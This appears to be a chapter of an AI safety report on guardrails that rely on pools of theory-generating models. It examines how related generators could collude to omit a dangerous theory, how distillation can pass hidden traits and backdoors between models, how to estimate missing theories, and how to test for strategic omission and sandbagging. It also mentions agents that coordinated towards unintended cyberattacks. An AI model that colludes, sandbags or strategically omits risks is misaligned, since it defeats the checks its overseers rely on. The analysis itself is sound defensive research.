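|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 24% | 2.4 |
| 2 | 70% | 7 |
| 1 | 100% | 10 |

It takes at least eight families to make proposing C the better choice.

Decision theorists disagree about whether a copy should treat its own choice as evidence of what the other copies will do. A copy that takes their choices as fixed might propose C because it expects the others to propose it. Under either view, nearly all the copies will propose C or nearly all will omit it, so nine extra copies add little protection.

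Training matters in this game because a generator that gains nothing when C stays hidden does best by proposing C, whatever the others do.

### Whether different systems would collude

Bengio and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems could collude without being programmed to, because cooperation is rational for two systems if it makes their goals easier to reach, even at people's expense. They single out collusion between several instances of one system, or between a system and its improved successors, because these are likely to share goals by construction. They add that very capable systems might cooperate more easily than people do, because they could communicate quickly, inspect each other's workings and reason better about whether to cooperate.

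A developer who trains a new generator may keep the old one in the pool as a convenient second opinion. If the new generator started from the old one's weights, the two belong to the same family and may omit the same theories.

There is some evidence of unplanned cooperation between AI agents. In some of the 2026 incidents mentioned earlier, agents coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. Bengio attributes such collaboration to overlapping goals. But those agents could communicate, unlike isolated generators.

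In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler rejected the view that highly capable systems would inevitably collude. His essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates the argument and gives six conditions that make collusion harder. The table shows how these conditions apply to a theory pool.

| Condition that makes collusion harder | Does a theory pool meet it? |
|---|---|
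| Many participants | Yes, if they come from many families |
| Collusion fails unless everyone takes part | Yes, because one proposal is enough |
| Different histories and opposed objectives | Only if developers arrange it |
| Limited communication | Yes, if the generators run separately |
| One-off decisions that others can't easily observe | Yes, if generators keep no memory between questions |
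| No shared knowledge of the strategic situation | Doubtful, because models learn from much of the same public text |

One-off decisions help prevent coordinated omission because a group that meets repeatedly can punish a member who breaks an agreement. The 2025 design already sends each question to a fresh instance of the system, with no memory of earlier questions.

Critics reply that systems much smarter than people would find ways to cooperate that their designers hadn't foreseen. They might not need to exchange messages if each could predict how the others reason. They also wouldn't need identical aims, since two systems can both gain from a deal unless their aims are exact opposites. Drexler answers that this shows only that some groups would collude. To prevent collusion, designers need only some arrangements that work. A capable system should also realise that the others differ from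 it and that any of them might expose the plan.

As critics argue, generators with different aims can still make the same omission. A generator selected for having few actions blocked and another selected for giving reassuring answers could both benefit from hiding C. But a third generator that gains nothing from hiding C would need some other reward for cooperating, and generators with no contact and no memory would struggle to arrange or deliver one. Developers therefore need generators that differ in what they gain from an omission, which may have little to do with how different their theories look.

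Another objection is that larger groups can be easier to organise. Dictators often keep their inner circles small because a plotter in a larger one is more likely to find enough supporters for a coup. But a coup doesn't need everyone's support, whereas keeping a theory out of the union of proposals requires every generator to omit it. If the pool instead admitted only theories that a majority proposed, five colluding generators out of ten could keep C out.

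Critics also doubt that copies would expose each other. Drexler accepts that copies need special care and recommends treating several of them as a single source of information for some purposes. His position is close to that of Bengio and colleagues, who worry most about related systems. Both arguments imply that a pool's protection depends on how many separate lineages it contains.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

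Two generators can be related even if neither was built from the other's weights. Developers often train a *student* model on the output of a *teacher* model, a process called *distillation*. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that distillation can pass on traits unrelated to the content of the training data, an effect they called *subliminal learning*.

In their main experiment, they told a teacher to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to owls and trained a student on the remaining sequences. The student came to prefer owls too. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and in the downloadable model Qwen2.5-7B.

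The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student had the same starting weights. A simplified calculation shows why that matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change Δ. Its outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how each output responds to each weight. A small training step towards the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and Δ is

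Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

Since the overlap can't be negative, the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the outputs are about. So it can pick up part of the change that made the teacher favor owls. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so this guarantee no longer holds.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced the trait to a single direction in the model's internal activity, called a *steering vector*. Telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its activity in this direction, and the student learns a similar shift from the numbers. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher while it generated the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait.

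Blank and colleagues also compared Qwen with OLMo, a model from a different developer. Adding OLMo's steering vector for a trait helped OLMo predict its own biased output but made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. They concluded that different models represent the same trait in different ways, which would explain why subliminal learning doesn't work between them.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that it sometimes does. They trained many pairs of small models, mostly from the Pythia family, and varied what the teacher and student had in common. They counted the runs in which the student's preference for an animal rose above that of every control student.

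| What the teacher and student shared | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Neither model family nor architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

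The rise is the increase, in percentage points, in the probability that the student names the animal. Chance would rarely have put more than about 4 percent of runs above every control, so the trait can pass between unrelated models. But it passed far more often and much more strongly between copies of the same model.

Sharing training text sometimes mattered more than sharing starting weights. Among pairs of OLMo models, the trait passed in 48 percent of runs when the models had the same training text but different starting weights, and in 37 percent when they had the same starting weights but different text. Tang and colleagues also found that some models passed traits on well as teachers but picked them up poorly as students, so a developer who shows that little passes from generator A to generator B can't assume that little passes from B to A.

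Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole network. Blank and colleagues found that traits passed only with this kind of training. But Tang and colleagues observed the effect in a small model when they trained all its weights. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the effect as brittle and leaves tests on closed frontier models to future work.

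### Training one generator on another's output

A second generator trained on the first one's theories will inherit any visible gaps, such as a lack of theories about cracked pipes, but developers can fill these with theories from repair records. Subliminal learning suggests that this might not be enough. Examples on unrelated subjects, such as crop yields or engine faults, could also pass on whatever tendency made the first generator omit cracked pipes, and nobody would find that tendency by reading them.

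The experiments above didn't test whether a habit of omitting theories can be passed on this way. It might be harder to pass on than a love of owls. Blank and colleagues found that students didn't pick up traits that a steering vector couldn't reproduce in the original model, and a single steering vector may not capture a tendency to omit theories only when they would block an action. But *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which students picked up backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only after a trigger.

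Such conditional behaviour is also harder to detect. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) introduces a method that finds and prevents the transfer of a hidden trait, even if nobody knows in advance what the trait is, but it assumes that the trait appears consistently across tasks. A generator that omits alarming theories only when an action is at stake would violate this assumption. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* instead identifies the trait from changes in the student's weights, which doesn't require access to the training data.

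It would be safer to prevent the problem by recording each generator's lineage and counting families rather than individual generators. Generators with the same starting weights should count as one family. If the starting weights differ, training one generator on another's output seems to create a weaker link, but a cautious developer would count those two as one family too.

Suppose a pool contains two generators fine-tuned from the same model, a third that started from different weights but was trained on the first one's theories, a fourth from an unrelated developer, and a simple program that lists every short theory. By a cautious count, these five sources form only three families, because the first three generators are related. The simple program is especially valuable because it has learned nothing from other models and so can't have inherited an aim from them. The fourth generator's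 independence is less certain, since its developer may not know or disclose where all its training data came from.

The estimator needs the same care if it learns from the generator's synthetic examples, as in the 2025 design. If both start from the same model, the generator might pass on a tendency to underrate certain dangers, and the estimator could then give C too little weight even when an unrelated generator proposes it.

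### Rewards for theories that others missed

Separate lineages make it harder for generators to hide a theory together. Developers might also try to make hiding less rewarding by rewarding a generator for each good theory that no other generator proposed. This should reduce accidental omissions by directing the search towards theories the other generators missed, but it is a poor defence against deliberate omission.

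In the omission game, a generator that proposes C earns the reward for a unique theory only if all nine others omit it. Hiding C also succeeds only in that case. If successful hiding is worth 10 points and a unique proposal is worth 1, hiding C earns ten times as many expected points as proposing it, however likely the others are to omit C. The table compares the expected points under three kinds of reward.

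| Choice | Each other generator omits C 90% of the time | Each other generator omits C 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Hide C | 3.9 | 0.40 |
| Propose C for 1 point, whatever the others do | 1 | 1 |
| Propose C for 1 point, shared among everyone who proposes it | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Propose C for 1 point, but only if nobody else does | 0.39 | 0.04 |

When the others omit C 70 percent of the time, only the unconditional reward makes proposing C the better choice. A reward for unique theories would deter hiding on its own only if it exceeded 10 points. The 2025 training target works more like the unconditional reward, because under it a generator should sample each theory in proportion to its posterior weight regardless of what the others propose. Developers could add a bonus for unique theories to that target, but the bonus shouldn't replace it.

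LawZero requires consequence-invariant training, which must not favour a predictor because of the effects of its answers. Extending this rule to generators would exclude a bonus for unique theories that is paid for each blocked action, but would allow one calculated from the theory's prior, its fit to past data and a fixed set of lists from the other generators. None of these three inputs would change if someone swapped heads and tails in future coin tosses, so a bonus based on them should also satisfy the formal version of the rule.

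The lists must stay fixed because generators that train together can influence each other. If generator A's proposals change what generator B learns, and B's proposals then change A's bonus, training could reward A for its effect on B. Developers can avoid this by training one generator at a time against saved lists. A bonus for theories that predict harm is a harder case because it depends only on a theory's content, yet may fail the formal test if relabelling the possible futures changes which theories earn it.

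In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest a way to keep predictions about the future from distorting explanations of the past. One part of the training objective trains the Predictor to explain past data. Another part trains it to predict future consequences from those explanations, but errors in these predictions can't change the explanations. A bonus for new explanations would belong in the first part. The team has not yet analysed whether this separation is enough to meet their formal condition.

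### The gap in the safety argument for several Predictors

The 2026 safety guarantee covers a single Predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave the question of whether it holds for several interacting Predictors to future work. A pool of generators that supplies one estimator could arguably count as a single Predictor, but the paper's assumptions would then have to hold for the whole pool. Adding a second estimator could guard against the first one's errors, but the guarantee would not cover the resulting system.

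Several Predictors that each pose an acceptable risk can together pose an unacceptable one. Suppose a Predictor counts as dangerous if it more than doubles the odds of a specified harm, and two Predictors each raise those odds by a factor of 1.8. Each is acceptable alone, but if their effects multiply, together they raise the odds by a factor of 3.24. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem for a single Predictor, since many individually acceptable answers could together cause too much harm.

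The guarantee also doesn't estimate how often both Predictors would be dangerous. Suppose training produces a dangerous Predictor once in 1,000 attempts. If two training runs are independent, both Predictors are dangerous once in a million attempts. But if the second Predictor is closely related to the first and is dangerous 90 percent of the time when the first is, both are dangerous 9 times in 10,000.

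Related Predictors also weaken the argument that serious harm requires many coordinated errors and that dangerous Predictors are therefore rare. Two copies of a Predictor will make many of the same errors without coordinating. A guarantee for several Predictors would therefore need to limit how often their dangerous errors coincide, and that limit would depend on their lineage.

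## Estimating what the candidate pool still lacks

Some theories will be missing from the pool no matter how a developer combines generators, random sampling and human contributions. Several methods can estimate how many are missing or how much they matter. These methods all start from theories that somebody already knows or that some source has already proposed, so they work least well when every source omits a theory for the same reason.

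### Tests with known answers

The simplest test is to take a problem whose valid theories a program can list, such as one of the genetic problems of Chen and colleagues, and count how many of those theories the pool contains. When there are too many to list, a tester can plant a theory by simulating data in which it is true. For example, an engineer could simulate a water network with a cracked main, give the generators the simulated pressure readings, and check whether any of them proposes a crack. If the pool contains all of 100 theories planted this way, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the pool misses less than about 3 percent of similar theories.

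But planted theories may be easier to find than real ones. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, describe how Harlan Mills proposed hiding artificial bugs in a program to estimate the number of real ones. If testers find 80 of 100 artificial bugs and 40 real ones, the estimate is 50 real bugs, which leaves ten to find. Later researchers objected that artificial bugs are much easier to spot. If the testers actually caught only 40 percent of the real bugs, there are 100 in total and 60 remain.

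A test with one planted theory per problem could also overstate coverage on questions where many theories fit. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on files with one to nine known security flaws. In C programs, Qwen2.5-72B found 91 percent of the flaws when each file had one, but only 39 percent when each had nine. The paper attributes this to a tendency to stop after finding a few.

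Historical records can provide more realistic answers. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) took 20 software projects as they stood at the start of 2025 and identified 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. AI agents then searched the old versions for bugs. The best single run found 20.8 percent of the maintainers' bugs. Most of the agents' other findings were also real bugs, but the mix of types differed from that of the maintainers' fixes. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19 percent of the agents' findings and 10 percent of the fixes, while failures to handle a supported kind of input made up 8 percent of the findings and 18 percent of the fixes. A tester who had planted only arithmetic mistakes would probably have overestimated the agents' ability to find other kinds of bugs.

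The test on past cases suggested earlier could use old accident investigations in the same way, giving the generators only the evidence available before investigators found the cause. Paina and colleagues checked whether their agents had learned the answers in training by testing whether they were better at finding bugs that maintainers had fixed early, and found no such pattern.

Even a perfect score would cover only explanations that somebody eventually found. Chen and colleagues likewise do not claim that their benchmark measures real scientific discovery, where nobody can list the valid theories in advance.

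### Estimating the total from overlap

An open question has no list of answers to check the pool against, but the overlap between sources gives some information about how much is missing. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations with a method called *capture-recapture*. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later count how many animals in a new catch have marks. If most do, the first catch probably included most of the population.

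For theories, a proposal that two generators share counts as a recapture. If one generator finds n₁ theories, the other finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the *Lincoln-Petersen estimate* of the total is

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

If two lists contain 40 and 30 theories, with 24 in common, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50. The lists contain 46 different theories between them, so about 4 are missing.

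El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the formula from a table with one unknown entry.

| | Generator 2 proposes it | Generator 2 omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Generator 1 proposes it | 24 | 16 |
| Generator 1 omits it | 6 | unknown |

If the generators find theories independently, the unknown entry should be 16 × 6 ÷ 24 = 4. If they don't, it is 4 × α, where α is the *odds ratio*. An α of 3 means the odds of generator 2 proposing a theory are three times as high when generator 1 proposes it as when generator 1 doesn't. We can't calculate α from the data, because doing so requires the unknown entry.

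If there are ten more theories that neither generator can find, the three known counts stay the same. The estimate is therefore still 50, although the true total is 60 and 14 theories are missing. If two generators deliberately leave out theory C, the cracked main, it also belongs in the unknown entry and doesn't affect the estimate.

Uneven difficulty causes the same error even when no theory is impossible to find. Suppose there are 100 theories, and each of two generators has a 90 percent chance of finding each theory in one half and a 10 percent chance for each in the other half. On average, each generator finds 50 theories and they share 41, so the estimated total is 50 × 50 ÷ 41, or about 61. Between them they have proposed 59, which suggests that only 2 are missing when 41 are.

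The estimate can also be too high. Generators trained to differ will share fewer theories, and a filter that misses paraphrases will undercount the shared theories. If the filter misses 6 of the 24 matches, the estimate rises from 50 to 67.

### How capture-recapture performs on software

Software inspections are a good test of the method because several people look for defects in the same document before they compare notes. Briand and colleagues used inspections in which NASA software professionals checked documents with a known number of defects. One document described a cash machine and had 29 defects, and another described a parking garage and had 27. The researchers compared the estimate from every possible group of two or more inspectors with the known total.

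The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough to use, and with three, even the most promising version had a median error above 27 percent. With four or five, the best versions, which allow some defects to be harder to find than others, had median errors of 5 to 16 percent. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimated the number of remaining defects, because software doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions.

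For four or more inspectors, Briand and colleagues recommend the *jackknife*, which relies on the number of defects that only one person found. In its simplest form, for k sources,

estimated total = number found + (k − 1) ÷ k × number found by only one source

If five generators propose 50 different theories and 10 of them come from only one generator, the jackknife estimate is 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 58. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most studies recommended the jackknife, but that reports from practical use were still needed.

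A developer could measure the usual error on past questions and try to correct for it. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) tried this with software inspections and found theoretical limits to the correction, which the data confirmed.

Estimates of the size of the web had a similar problem. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) describes how researchers in 1998 estimated the web's size from the overlap between six search engines. They knew that the engines tended to find the same pages, so they treated their result as a minimum. A later analysis that allowed some pages to be easier to find than others gave a figure about 2.5 times as high.

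Tests of recent AI agents show how far off the estimate can be. Paina and colleagues ran one model ten times and collected 7,472 different findings. A method that treats every finding as equally likely to be found put the total at 7,577, which would leave only 105 to find. Yet the last five runs added 1,783 new findings. For another model, five runs produced an estimated 97 percent of all findings but only 26.7 percent of the maintainers' bugs.

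Part of the reason is that the two percentages measure different things. The overlap between runs shows how much of its own repertoire an agent has used up, while the maintainers' list shows how much of the real problem that repertoire covers. Within the same type of bug, repeated runs typically overlapped about six times as much with each other as with the maintainers' fixes. The statistical model that best fitted the runs has no upper limit on the number of findings, because an agent can keep producing rare ones, more and more of them false. An estimated total for a theory pool could have the same problem if it counts bad theories along with good ones.

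In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) apply capture-recapture to instructions that improve a model's performance, collected from web searches, a language model's suggestions and an automatic optimiser. They stress that the estimate covers only what these sources could still find, and that one unseen instruction could have an unexpectedly large effect. For a guardrail, an estimate of 4 missing theories is reassuring only if none of them resembles the cracked main.

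### The chance that the next draw is new

*Good-Turing* estimation measures probability instead of counting theories. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where they were breaking codes. Applied to a generator, it estimates the chance that the next draw will be a theory that hasn't appeared yet:

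unseen probability ≈ number of theories seen exactly once ÷ number of draws

If 200 draws include 6 theories that appear only once, the estimate is 3 percent, because comparing each draw with the other 199 shows that 6 of the 200 contain a theory the others lack.

A sample of 200 gives only a rough answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the error after N draws is at most

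1 ÷ N + 2.42 × √(ln(4 ÷ γ) ÷ N)

For 200 draws and 95 percent confidence, this bound on the error is 36 percentage points. It holds for any generator. Typical errors are much smaller, but guaranteeing an error of at most one percentage point would take about 260,000 draws.

Good-Turing estimates how often the generator would propose something new, not how plausible the new theory would be, so the 3 percent is not the share of posterior weight to reserve for unproposed theories. Suppose theory C has 10 percent of the posterior weight, but the generator never proposes it and instead produces theory A 133 times in 200 draws and theory B 67 times. No theory appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero even though C is missing. Conversely, a generator that writes many different nonsensical theories would have a high unseen probability but might be missing almost no posterior weight.

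The two quantities match if the generator proposes theories in proportion to their posterior weight, as it is meant to in the 2025 design. A generator that suppresses a theory proposes it less often than its weight warrants, so the estimate is least reliable when theories are being suppressed, which is also when a developer most needs it.

An untested variant would add up the importance weights of the theories seen once, instead of counting those theories. On average, the sum is close to the missing posterior weight, as long as the generator has some chance of proposing every theory. But if the generator rarely proposes C, the sum is as erratic as the importance-sampling estimates described earlier.

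### Removing one source at a time

A guardrail's operator may care more about whether one source could change a decision by omitting a theory than about how many theories are missing. A *leave-one-out test* checks this by removing each source in turn and recalculating the estimate. In the pumping example, removing the only source of C lowers the estimated chance of a burst from 6.1 to 0.1 percent, and the guardrail would then allow the action, so the decision to block it depends entirely on that source. The test takes little computation because the system already has every list and only has to recalculate the weights.

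If two copies of the same model both propose C, removing only one leaves the estimate unchanged, so the pool appears to have a backup. The operator should therefore also remove each family of related generators as a group. If the estimate falls to 0.1 percent when both copies are removed, the decision depends on a single family.

In the 2026 design, the same test checks whether the estimator is coherent, because removing the statement about the crack should leave the estimate at 6.1 percent.

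The operator can run the test on thousands of past questions. If removing one of ten similar sources changes 2 decisions in 1,000 on average, adding an eleventh of the same kind would probably change at most about 2. The jackknife uses similar reasoning. In the example with five generators, removing one loses 2 theories on average, and the method multiplies this loss by 4 to estimate that 8 are missing.

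Leave-one-out tests can't detect a theory that no source proposes. If C never entered the pool, the estimate stays at 0.1 percent no matter which source the operator removes.

### Testing for strategic omission

None of these methods can distinguish accidental from strategic omission. Researchers can look for strategic omission by comparing how often a generator omits a theory on matched questions that differ only in whether the theory would change a decision. In one version of this test, described earlier, researchers tell the generator in half of the trials that an action awaits approval. But mentioning an action might also prompt the generator to think about practical problems, which could change its proposals without any strategic intent.

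A closer match would mention the same action every time and vary only the guardrail's threshold, which the researchers would tell the generator. The table shows how the threshold determines which omissions matter in the pumping example.

| Threshold | All three theories in the pool | C missing | A missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Block | Allow | Block |
| 10% | Allow | Allow | Block |

Leaving out C changes the decision only at the 1 percent threshold, and leaving out A changes it only at 10 percent. If a generator's omissions don't depend on their effect on the decision, it should omit each theory equally often at both thresholds. A generator biased toward approval should omit C more often at 1 percent, and one biased toward blocking should omit A more often at 10 percent.

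Existing experiments on deception offer useful methods. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) has a model secretly choose one of ten numbers and then answer questions about its choice. Every condition uses the same numbers, and the researchers write the model's earlier replies, so the conditions differ only in selected parts of the prompt.

*Propensities Please* (2026) tests for *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. In the first condition, the model sees only the question. In the second, it is also told that it has answered ten questions correctly so far, and that models with more than ten correct answers will lose some of their capabilities. A wrong answer in the second condition counts as sandbagging only if the model answered the same question correctly in the first, which shows that it can, and another model concludes from the transcript that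 the wrong answer was deliberate.

Selecting questions this way could produce a false alarm for theory generators. A generator might propose C in 60 percent of attempts regardless of the threshold. If researchers keep the questions on which it proposed C once, it will still omit C in 40 percent of later attempts. Researchers should therefore choose the questions first, then collect new answers at both thresholds.

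They would also need about 290 attempts at each threshold to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the omission rate from 20 to 30 percent. To detect a rise from 20 to 22 percent with the same probability, they would need about 6,500 at each.

If researchers assign the thresholds at random and find a reliable difference, they can conclude that the threshold affected what the generator proposed. If the generator leaves out C mainly when doing so would get the action approved, that is good evidence of strategic omission, although it doesn't show how often the generator does this in other situations.

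A negative result establishes less, because it rules out only a large effect of the threshold on the theories and questions tested. The generator might respond only to a cue the researchers didn't include, and the earlier warnings about fixed habits and recognised tests also apply. Using real questions from the system's records and changing only the threshold would make the test harder to recognise. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes methods for detecting sandbagging as underdeveloped, which is another reason not to rely on a negative result.

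Bengio and colleagues expect similar difficulty in checking whether training is consequence-invariant. A tester can show from a predictor's answers that it violates their formal definition only by finding a relabelling of possible futures that changes those answers. They therefore call the definition a specification rather than a practical test of behaviour. They think developers could instead design a training objective that meets the requirement by construction.

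### Searching many trained Predictors for danger

The 2026 safety argument assumes that dangerous Predictors are very rare among those with similar training error. Bengio and colleagues suggest a way to challenge this assumption:

1. Train many Predictors from independent random starting weights.
2. Group them by training error.
3. Search each group for Predictors that would cause harm even with the guardrail in place, especially the groups where training usually ends.

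Finding many dangerous Predictors in one group would refute the claim that they are extremely rare there, but finding none would not be enough to confirm it. If researchers find no danger in 300 Predictors, they can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 1 percent are dangerous, assuming the search never misses one. If the search catches only half of the dangerous Predictors, the limit rises to about 2 percent. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million Predictors, even with a perfect search.

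The theorem's R_shell is also hard to sample directly, because very few randomly initialised networks would have low error before training. Bengio and colleagues suggest using methods from statistical physics to explore networks at a chosen error level. They say that certifying safety would require either carefully calibrated sampling of this kind or a structural argument for why dangerous Predictors are rare.

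Developers could adapt the procedure to theory generators by training many from different random starts and counting how many propose each theory in a known-answer test. This would measure each theory's difficulty and help separate hard theories from those that no generator of this kind can propose. If only 5 percent of generators propose a theory, training 59 of them gives a 95 percent chance that at least one will.
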